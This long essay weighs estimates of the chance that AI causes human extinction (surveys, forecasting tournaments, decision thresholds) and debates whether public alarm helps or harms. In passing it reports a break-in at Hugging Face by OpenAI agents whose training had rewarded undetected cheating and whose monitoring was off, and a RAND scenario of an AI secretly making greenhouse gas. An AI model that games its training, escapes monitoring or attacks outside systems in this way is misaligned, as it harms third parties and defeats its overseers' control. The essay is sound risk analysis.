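A rule of ignoring any outcome less likely than one in 10,000 makes decisions depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A ticket that gives a 50% chance of ten happy years is plainly worth having. But those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each less likely than one in 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that someone who lists those ways separately would have to ignore them all and treat the ticket as worthless.

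Dividing a risk into shorter periods can also take it below the threshold. A 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years is about one in 365,000 per day. A government using Buffon's threshold would take the ten-year risk seriously but ignore the daily one. The same problem arises when many people share the work of reducing a risk. If 100,000 campaigners together reduce the risk by one in 10,000, each contributes an average reduction of one in a billion, so none of them would campaign if they all applied a threshold of one in a million.

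Beckstead and Thomas solve part of this problem with a rule they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and uses a thin slice at each end only to break ties. All the ways everyone might die now fall at the same end of the ranking, so dividing them more finely no longer makes them negligible. However, the rule still has a sharp cutoff. If the slice is one in 10,000, a danger slightly more likely than that counts, while one slightly less likely counts for almost nothing, and no principle explains why the cutoff should be there.

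Ignoring risks below some threshold might still be a sensible habit for people with limited time. Regulators in the United States have often treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as too small to pursue. An official can accept that such a risk is above zero and still decide that work on something else would be more useful.

### Whether the risk from AI is that small

Ignoring probabilities below one in a million, or even one in 10,000, would not exclude the figures that people quote for AI. In 2022, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent, or about one in 260, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That is among the lowest estimates to come from a careful exercise, yet many households insure against fires that are less likely.

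Other estimates are far higher. Hubinger's was over 10 per cent within a decade. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, compares the odds to a coin toss, though *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time limit. It also includes a reported estimate of 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The interviews came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that largely shares Coxon's views. It found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not a representative sample.

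So the comparison with Pascal's mugging fails for anyone who believes even the lowest of these numbers. The mugger also starts with the stakes, working out how much he must promise and then promising it. Most people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent based that figure on how AI is developing, and they would give the same figure if the world held half as many people.

Some arguments for alarm do resemble a mugging, though. An advocate may start with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and, when pressed, claim that one in a billion would be enough because trillions of future lives are at stake. The philosopher Dylan Balfour examines this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. The new mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute but realistic chance that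 an everyday action will affect it, without claiming any magical powers. Anyone who accepts the one-in-a-billion argument should probably accept the mugger's argument too.

The case for acting also depends on the chance that the action prevents the catastrophe, which is smaller than p(doom), rather than on p(doom) itself. If the danger is 10 per cent and a campaign removes a thousandth of it, the campaign has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. For a single campaigner, the chance may be one in many millions. The EA Forum entry replies that the same is true of voting. One ballot almost never decides an election, but people do not call voting Pascal's mugging, because the outcome affects millions and has to be settled by somebody's votes.

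According to a summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* also concludes that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without making the far future unimportant. The comparison with voting holds for the size of the chance, but it is weaker on whether the action helps, because a voter knows that her ballot helps her candidate, while a campaigner has to find out whether frightening people does any good.

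### Shrinking a weak estimate

A probability that would be large enough to matter if correct may still be little better than a guess. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction for weak estimates in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). He argued that a donor who reads that a project does a spectacular amount of good should remember that most projects do not. She should combine the new estimate with her prior (what she believed beforehand), giving the estimate less weight when its likely error is larger.

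If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, and the prior is centred on zero, the rule is simple:

adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far values typically lie from the average. Suppose projects of some type typically differ from the average by 10 units of benefit, so the prior variance is 100. The claimed benefit of a new project is 50 units. If such claims are typically wrong by 10 units, the error variance is also 100, and the donor should expect 25 units. If they are typically wrong by 100 units, the error variance is 10,000, and she should expect about half a unit. A claim of 5,000 units with a typical error of 10,000 shrinks to 0.005 units, the smallest expected benefit of the three, so she can reasonably decline to fund that project.

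*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they consider how far this will protect him from future muggers.

Karnofsky's rule can drastically weaken the case for alarm. In the earlier example, a campaign would save 820,000 lives in expectation. A sceptic might believe that campaigns typically save or lose around 10,000 lives, and that the estimate could easily be wrong by a million. The rule then reduces 820,000 lives to 82. For somebody who accepts the same margin of error but thinks that campaigns about AI typically save or lose a million lives, the rule reduces the estimate only by half, to 410,000. The results differ only because the priors differ, and there is no record of past campaigns against extinction on which to base a prior.

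A bell curve also makes extreme values almost impossible, so the formula shrinks estimates for the best actions far too much in a field where a few actions matter thousands of times more than the rest, as vaccines do in medicine. The formula corrects estimates of what an action achieves, so it can't be used to correct a p(doom) of 10 per cent. Karnofsky himself did not conclude that AI was a distraction. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, made the danger from advanced AI one of its main causes.

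### What AI researchers say when asked

The possible error in a p(doom) depends partly on the evidence for it. The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which Alexander cites, is the fourth of these surveys. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that have since frightened people.

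Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10 per cent), and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people they had invited by mistake. The main question was about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

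*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous round, in 2023, 1,321 people answered the same question with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Opinion moved less than the doubling of the median suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

With a response rate of 10 per cent, the 51 per cent amounts to about 760 people, or some 4 per cent of the addresses. Those who did not reply might be less worried, or just busy. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers with little interest in the danger may never have opened the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had looked for such bias and reported that most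 groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But that check compares people by known characteristics, so it cannot show what those who did not reply think about extinction. The organisers also believe that staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less, which could bias the results the other way.

The wording may matter as much as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea. The survey's questions about automation show the problem with wording more clearly. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. The two conditions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap, and Portfolio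 reports that the organisers are not sure what does. If rephrasing a question can move a forecast by half a century, a median of 10 per cent for an unprecedented event should carry a wide margin of error.

Even so, the survey shows that many people who publish AI research do not consider the danger negligible. They agreed much less about what to do about it. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than at present, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. Far more, 72 per cent, supported more safety research. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, because a researcher can give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

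The estimate varies greatly with who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their version asked about unimpeded AI development. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10 per cent, with far less spread than among human researchers. The agreement confirms little, because language models learn from human writing, which by then contained a great deal about p(doom).

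### The forecasting tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Zachary Jacobs and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent. The study was an attempt to improve on a questionnaire. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and debated them in teams. The organisers recruited the participants, so there is no response rate to compare with a survey's, and people who volunteer for months of discussion about existential risks may be unusual.

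The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000 and set a deadline of 2100. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' median. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' estimate was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, hardly narrowed the gap.

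The experts knew more about AI, but people who choose to study a danger usually thought it serious to begin with. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, mostly on questions about the next few months or years. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress. The superforecasters did so by more, which counts modestly against them, but a wrong forecast about mathematics does not show that either group was wrong about extinction.

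People often repeat figures from this tournament without saying which participants gave them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. That estimate came from one half of the participants, and the article doesn't mention that the other half said 0.38 per cent.

### The argument against using such numbers

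The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these figures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with fires, but AI has never killed everyone, and there are no similar events that people agree to count instead. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use orbits and the laws of physics to find the chance of an asteroid strike, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as guesses that look like measurements because they are written as percentages.

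A forecaster's good record on elections and wars does not make the guess reliable, because it is little evidence of skill with events that almost never happen. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, a forecaster who says 1 per cent is wrong by a factor of ten, but on average her score is only 0.00008 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, than if she had given the true chance. Detecting that error would take a very long series of such questions, whereas extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast.

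Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to justify restrictions on people with reasons they could be expected to accept, and that someone else's hunch is a poor reason. They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one.

Some people who quote high numbers would accept much of this criticism. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton, in the same interview in which he defended Hubinger's figure, said nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The criticism also applies to low figures. If 10 per cent is a guess, so are 0.38 per cent and zero. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to stop quoting p(doom) as evidence, but their criticism doesn't suggest that the danger is small.

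*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, goes further and proposes replacing the single number with an examination of the possible routes to disaster and the assumptions behind each one. Its best example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought it plausible that an AI could secretly manufacture enough of some potent greenhouse gas to do so. The essay asks why an AI that could commandeer factories on that scale couldn't also make more warheads. That is a fair question, and readers given only an overall probability would not have known to ask it.

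The essay is less convincing when it explains away the attack on Hugging Face. According to the essay, OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, the agents then faced impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment, and the company had deliberately switched off its standard safeguards. Even if all this is true, it isn't very reassuring, because a future company might make the same mistakes with a far more capable system, which is roughly what Coxon and Hubinger fear.

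An analysis of particular routes to catastrophe covers only the routes that somebody has thought of. Hinton told the BBC that a superintelligent AI would have countless ways to get rid of people. Nobody can check this claim, and a critic may reasonably refuse to act on unnamed dangers. But an analyst who leaves them out has in effect given them a probability of zero.

The writers are more convincing when they say that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that killed a few billion people without causing extinction would be unthinkable too. But lower standards bring much higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds. They judged that, if present practice continues, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome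 by 2030. Here "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold lower than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That 10 per cent and the researchers' 10 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment therefore refer to very different events.

### Deciding without a number

The standard reply to people who refuse to use such probabilities is that a government must either pay for a precaution or not, and its choice implies a rough belief about the odds. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, the programme is worth its price if the chance of catastrophe in the coming decade exceeds about one in 6,500. A minister who turns it down may say that she rejects all probabilities, but she is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

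The reply is right that the minister cannot avoid choosing, but wrong if it means that every choice rests on a precise p(doom). She may doubt that the programme would work, or think that her government has no right to spend the money on a contested danger. She may also be using a rule other than expected value, such as guarding against the worst case or choosing an option that turns out tolerably under many different assumptions. An observer cannot infer her probability from her decision without knowing all this.

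The minister does not always need a precise estimate of the risk. The $10 billion programme is worth its price if the risk exceeds one in 6,500, and both the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the experts' 3 per cent are far above that. Narayanan and Kapoor could support this type of policy. Suppose, however, that a pause in AI development would also remove a tenth of the risk but would cost $1 trillion. On the same valuation, the pause is worth its price only if the risk exceeds about 1.5 per cent. It is therefore justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters', and the minister has to choose between them without evidence that could show which is more accurate. If she were deciding whether to alarm the public, she would not know the cost either.

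## The case that alarm does more harm than good

Nobody has worked out how much harm it does to frighten a whole population, whereas a minister choosing a vaccine programme can find out roughly what it costs. Critics of alarm suspect that its advocates have assumed the harm is zero.

### Pinker's argument in 2018

In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that a false alarm about a catastrophe can itself be a catastrophe, though many people assume it leads, at worst, to a few unnecessary precautions. His examples are the imaginary "missile gap" behind the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the case for invading Iraq in 2003. He also thinks that talk of new dangers gives governments excuses. The great powers, he says, refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first partly because they want the option of using them against other supposed existential threats, such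 as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

He also wants people to devote their limited money, brainpower and anxiety to climate change and nuclear war, which he considers unmistakable dangers. People are bad at judging small probabilities and go by how easily they can picture an event. If they can picture a robot uprising as vividly as a nuclear exchange, they may fear the two equally. The more disasters they can imagine, the more likely they think it is that something terrible will happen.

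He most fears that alarm will make people fatalistic, since nobody has a reason to give up fossil fuels or press a government about its nuclear weapons if humanity is finished anyway. He cites a 2013 survey in which people who expected their way of life to end often agreed that they should look after their own. He also quotes the environmental communicator Elin Kelsey, who objects to scientists telling seven-year-olds that the planet is ruined.

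Pinker acknowledges the objection that people's feelings are irrelevant if the danger is real. He answers, as Narayanan and Kapoor later did, that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are guesses. He adds that several things push these guesses upwards, including that frightening examples come to mind easily and that commentators who predict disaster seem serious while calmer ones seem naive. But people inside the AI companies may be under pressure to give lower estimates, if Coxon is right that his superiors sound calmer in public than in private.

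The argument also depends on AI being one of the false alarms. Pinker compares it to the Y2K bug, the computer failure that many people feared would occur on 1 January 2000. He rejects two reasons an AI might destroy humanity. The first is that it might want power, but he considers the lust for power a product of human evolution that a designed machine need not share. The second is that it might pursue a harmless goal too single-mindedly. He says this would require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine would also have to be able to rewire brains yet misunderstand what people asked for.

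The idea that engineers could be foolish seems less far-fetched since the break-in at Hugging Face. *A doutrina do choque da IA* (Kaufman, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, nobody had enabled the real-time monitoring meant to catch out-of-control agents. Dora Kaufman, who teaches at a university in São Paulo, opposes alarm, but she takes the incident as evidence that the industry neglects proper safety procedures.

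### The dangers Pinker accepts in 2026

Pinker's view of AI has changed more than his view of alarming the public. The subtitle of his September letter to Alexander is "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." The "may be" is more cautious than anything in the 2018 essay. The first scenario he dismisses in the letter is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. His November essay, according to its subtitle, explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". IT之家 reports that the safety engineering he recommends also depends on accountability and human control.

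Pinker now counts bioterrorism among the real dangers. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to the 2018 chapter, criticises him for playing it down on the ground that biological weapons have played so little part in modern warfare. It also quotes his advice not to build a "Doomsday Computer" and objects that somebody might build one by accident. AI companies have been more reckless than he expected, which makes such an accident harder to rule out.

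Other critics of alarm also propose their own approaches. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* expects AI to do real damage through hackers, hostile states and occasional model misbehaviour, and recommends "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". Breakthrough Journal argues that the useful measures are more immediate and less sweeping than either those who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose. A Korea Times editorial finds it encouraging that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests even as they become more capable, though it also mentions that OpenAI withheld its latest model because of safety concerns.

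These critics assume that companies and governments will do the engineering and oversight without pressure from a frightened public. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI had safeguards but did not use them. Critics can say that the solution is known and routine, while advocates of alarm can answer that a company won't use its safeguards if nobody is watching it.

Some critics go further and say that fear gets in the way of the practical work of overseeing AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (July 2026) calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems, and warns that a "terrifying fantasy" could drown out sober discussion of how to do it. That prediction does not fit the events of autumn 2026 well. Within weeks of Coxon's warning, AI executives had promised outside audits, which is close to what Persuasion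 had asked for in July. Fear did not prevent that promise, though it may not have caused it.

### Costs and backfire

Even if critics are right about every effect they describe, those effects do not all weigh equally against a danger to eight billion people. Some harm people and institutions without changing the chance of catastrophe, but alarm that backfires makes catastrophe more likely.

Anxiety is an ordinary harm. A child who lies awake over AI suffers, but this doesn't make AI more dangerous. Distraction can do much more harm. Kaufman reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru thinks the apocalyptic story helps the industry avoid facing the harm it already does. When a bridge collapses, Gebru says, people ask who built it and what safety tests it had, not whether the bridge "decided" to fall. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going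 to kill all humans*, also thinks that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. Ball complains that people in the industry are readily believed, while journalists ignore its critics or label them sceptics.

Fear can also lead people to lose their freedom. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* notes that frightened democracies have turned to emergency powers and recognized the damage only after the fear had passed. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, some people blamed the violence on those who warn of extinction. Shapira disputes that charge in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*.

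The main argument that the warnings backfired comes from Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Many of the people who warn about AI wanted to slow it down, at least until somebody could make it safe. By announcing that language models were about to change the world, he argues, they gave the companies free publicity, helped them grow, and encouraged the White House to think the technology essential to the nation's survival. IT之家 notes the irony that many of the people driving the race to release new models come from the group that had been warning about the dangers. If Marcus is right, the warnings sped up what the warners feared. He also blames the warners for a different danger from the one they warned about, which is that governments will use unreliable AI in war and kill thousands or millions of people.

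Some of the harms alarm causes can also make it backfire by raising the chance of catastrophe. A scientist whose prediction fails loses some of her reputation, which mostly hurts her. But Kaufman fears that repeated alarms make people stop believing warnings, so that they respond too weakly when a real danger arrives. If that danger is AI, the lost credibility has made catastrophe more likely. Fatalism does the same if it stops voters from demanding safety laws.

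How much each kind of harm matters depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, could accept a great deal of anxiety and some bad laws in return for a modest cut in that figure, but he has more reason than most to worry that alarm will backfire and raise it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion can nearly ignore backfire, because a slightly higher chance would still be negligible. Her judgement depends on the harm from anxiety and distraction. Pinker's 2018 argument is closer to this second view, since his examples of what fatalists will neglect are fossil fuels and nuclear weapons, not AI.

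Alarm can do enormous harm even when it doesn't backfire. Persuasion points out that an AI capable of designing a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and that a ban could leave people without tools against pandemics, famine or an asteroid. The vaccine is a better example than the asteroid because, as Pinker's essay notes, finding dangerous asteroids and nudging them off course is already technically feasible.

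### When backfire outweighs success

Large stakes do not answer the worry that alarm could backfire, because they also increase the harm if it does. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers, and is not one the critics make. In the earlier example, alarm cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, saving 820,000 lives in expectation. Suppose it backfires and instead raises the risk to 1.02 per cent. It would then cause 1.64 million additional deaths in expectation.

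If every alarm either works or backfires, and *p* is the chance that it backfires, the alarm does net harm when

2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3

This condition does not depend on the population or the initial risk. If the risk were 10 per cent, or a trillion future lives were also at stake, the benefit of success and the harm of backfire would grow in the same proportion, and the threshold would still be one third. More generally, if success lowers the risk by a fraction *a* of its value and backfire raises it by a fraction *b*, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

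| Size of backfire compared with success | Alarm does net harm if the chance of backfire exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equally large | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Ten times as large | 9% |

Ordinary costs, by contrast, matter less as the risk of catastrophe grows. Suppose the alarm also does harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths, through panic, bad laws and so on, whether or not it works. With a 1 per cent risk, the threshold falls from 33 to about 29 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk, it is almost back to 33 per cent, because the same harm is small beside the lives at stake. Advocates are right that enormous stakes can outweigh ordinary costs, but they cannot lift the threshold above one third in this example.

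Critics may need to show much less than a one-in-three chance of backfire, because many campaigns change nothing. Suppose a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of having no effect on the risk, a 25 per cent chance of reducing it and a 15 per cent chance of increasing it. If backfiring would do twice as much harm as success would do good, the campaign does net harm on average, because backfire is more than half as likely as success.

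Nobody has measured these chances for AI, so the calculation favours neither side.

### Replies to Pinker

Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, wrote a long, almost sentence-by-sentence rebuttal of Pinker's 2018 chapter. When Pinker asks what harm there could be in "getting people to think" about terrible risks, Torres asks which people he means. Scientists and officials can study a danger without frightening the public. When the public is told, the effect depends largely on how they are warned. Torres contrasts George W. Bush's speeches about Iraq with the "clinical" warnings of scholars such as the astronomer Martin Rees. This is a good defence of warning the public but a weaker defence of alarming them, because a clinical warning does not try to frighten anyone.

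Torres also accuses Pinker of cherry-picking. Some dire warnings were correct, including those about Germany in the 1930s, and worry about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with. Neither writer's examples show how often alarms help or harm, because each chose examples that supported their own argument.

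To illustrate fatalism, Pinker quotes a *New York Times* article for the view that "humanity is screwed". Torres checked the article, a review of a book about nuclear weapons, and found that the reviewer meant somebody would probably use such a weapon again, not that extinction was certain. Torres adds that hardly any serious scholar of these risks thinks humanity is doomed. Rees's warnings resemble those of a doctor who tells a patient that he has a 50 per cent chance of dying unless he changes his habits, but patients do not always take in the condition. The title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional, and a reader who is sure that somebody will build it may conclude that everyone will die.

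Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, endorses Torres's rebuttal and calls it crushing. He himself complains that Pinker had repeated the same misunderstandings about AI since 2014. At a 2017 panel in Brussels, Häggström explained the difference between an AI's final and instrumental goals, and Pinker then made a mistake that the explanation should have prevented. According to the theory of instrumental goals, a machine with almost any final goal has reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, so it could be dangerous without a human-like desire to dominate. If the theory is right, it answers Pinker's point about evolution, but it doesn't address his claims about fear and fatalism. One reader commented, in Swedish, that Torres's article seemed to have made its audience more committed to Pinker's views, and that people should be careful because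 such arguments easily "backfire".

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander criticizes Pinker's record as a forecaster. He cites remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which, as he reads them, Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2023, for example, Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later models easily solved such puzzles. If people trust warnings less after a prediction of doom fails, they should trust reassurances less after one of those fails as well.

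Keeping quiet can also do harm. If insiders are frightened but speak calmly, legislators may reasonably infer that there is no hurry. This harm is harder to see than the damage from a panic, since it may consist of laws that never passed. A fair comparison would therefore include the harm done by keeping quiet about real dangers as well as by raising alarm about imaginary ones. Pinker does not attempt this comparison in his 2018 essay, and Marcus says only that hype is "perhaps in part" to blame for the government's behaviour. Advocates of alarm are no more precise about the good it does, and since they propose to frighten millions of people, they should have to provide at least a rough estimate.

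### Could safety work make things worse?

Critics who prefer engineering to alarm usually assume that engineering helps. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also question this assumption. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, which would then probably kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

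They then apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful the AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make the AI more powerful, in expectation, by the time of its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

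If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer in ways that only postpone the failure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise to reject. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not grow more dangerous over time.

The obvious candidate is that safety measures are certain to fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows, as an optimist may hope, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes a precision that causing harm does not. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. Suppose that without a safety programme a weak AI is sure to kill 10,000 people, after which the danger is over, and that with the programme the only possible failure would kill a million.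 The programme still saves lives in expectation if it keeps the chance of that failure below 1 per cent, which is very demanding but not impossible.

People may also learn from small failures, or reduce the damage from large ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that lessons spread slowly, and that reducing the damage may encourage faster development. They concede more about disasters that come in a series. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and nobody can save the town or the city, one should obviously save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. The severity of the first failure is therefore a poor guide to the total harm.

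Cappelen and colleagues' argument against safety work is awkward for Pinker because it applies to the careful engineering he recommends. It applies much less to a halt, which would bring the climber down instead of helping her up. They say that taking their conclusion seriously could mean banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. If passing such a ban requires frightened voters, their argument also gives a reason to alarm the public.

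### The questions that decide the case

Whether alarm does more harm than good depends on what people, companies and governments do when they hear it:

- Do warnings of extinction lead people to act, to give up or to stop listening?
- Does attention to extinction reduce the attention paid to AI's present harms and to other dangers, or increase it?
- When a predicted disaster fails to arrive, do people distrust the next warning, and how long does the distrust last?
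- Does fear make companies and governments slow down or hurry, and are the laws they pass in a fright better than none?
- Do warnings of extinction make violence more likely?
- Would companies and governments do the engineering and accept the oversight if the public were calm?
- Where alarm does change the risk, how likely is it to raise it rather than lower it, and by how much?

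## The case for judging the warning by its truth

Some people think the first question to ask about a warning that AI may kill people is whether it is true. Critics of alarm mostly ask what happens after the public hears it, and those who put truth first regard this talk of panic and fatalism as a way of changing the subject.

### The appeal to consequences

It is a fallacy, known as the appeal to consequences, to argue that a claim must be false because believing it would do harm. A patient's terror at a biopsy result has no bearing on whether the tumour is malignant. Similarly, if fear of AI led students to drop out of university, that harm would not be evidence that AI is safe. The fallacy also works in the other direction. A campaigner who thinks frightened voters would demand good laws may start to overestimate the evidence that AI could cause extinction.

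Critics of alarm don't necessarily commit this fallacy. Pinker thinks that talk of doom makes people fatalistic, but he has separate reasons for finding the scenarios implausible. He would commit the fallacy only if he offered the fatalism as evidence that the danger is small. Readers can still make that mistake themselves, because someone who agrees that talk of doom frightens children may feel that she has learned something about the danger of AI.

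There are also practical reasons to ask first whether a warning is true. Nobody can weigh its effects without some view of the risk, and it is hard to learn from people who choose their words for effect. If such an executive sounds calm, listeners cannot tell whether he thinks the risk is low or has decided not to upset anyone.

Taken literally, the warning "AI may kill everyone" is true even if the chance is one in a billion. A more useful warning gives a probability, such as a 5 per cent chance by 2100, but no single outcome can prove that figure right or wrong. Judging such a warning by its truth means asking whether the evidence supports a figure near 5 per cent and whether the speaker believes it.

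Even when a warning is well supported, someone still has to decide whether and how to give it, because asserting something is an act. A man who knows that a cinema is on fire, for example, still has to choose between shouting and asking the ushers to open the doors.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about how much the consequences of error should influence what a scientist asserts. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure Manhattan Project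 scientists had wanted to be that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

Imagine a researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 per cent. On Rudner's view, being 95 per cent sure that nothing terrible will happen is not enough for her to declare AI safe. Suppose that a needless warning does harm *F*, and that silence about a real danger does harm *M*, meaning only the harm that a warning would have prevented. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, she should warn when

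*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If silence would be 99 times as harmful as a needless warning, the threshold is 1 per cent and she should speak. If it would be only nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 per cent and she should not.

This rule tells her when to act on a danger. It would be absurd to use it to decide what to state as fact, because she would then announce that AI will kill everyone, a claim she thinks is 95 per cent likely to be false. A police officer may reasonably clear a stadium because of a 5 per cent chance of a bomb, but he should not tell the crowd that there is a bomb.

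Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. He argued that they should leave decisions to others because they cannot foresee every use of their results. A doctor giving children a polio vaccine, for example, needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than someone giving it to animals. On this view, our researcher should report the 5 per cent estimate and let voters and legislators decide what to do.

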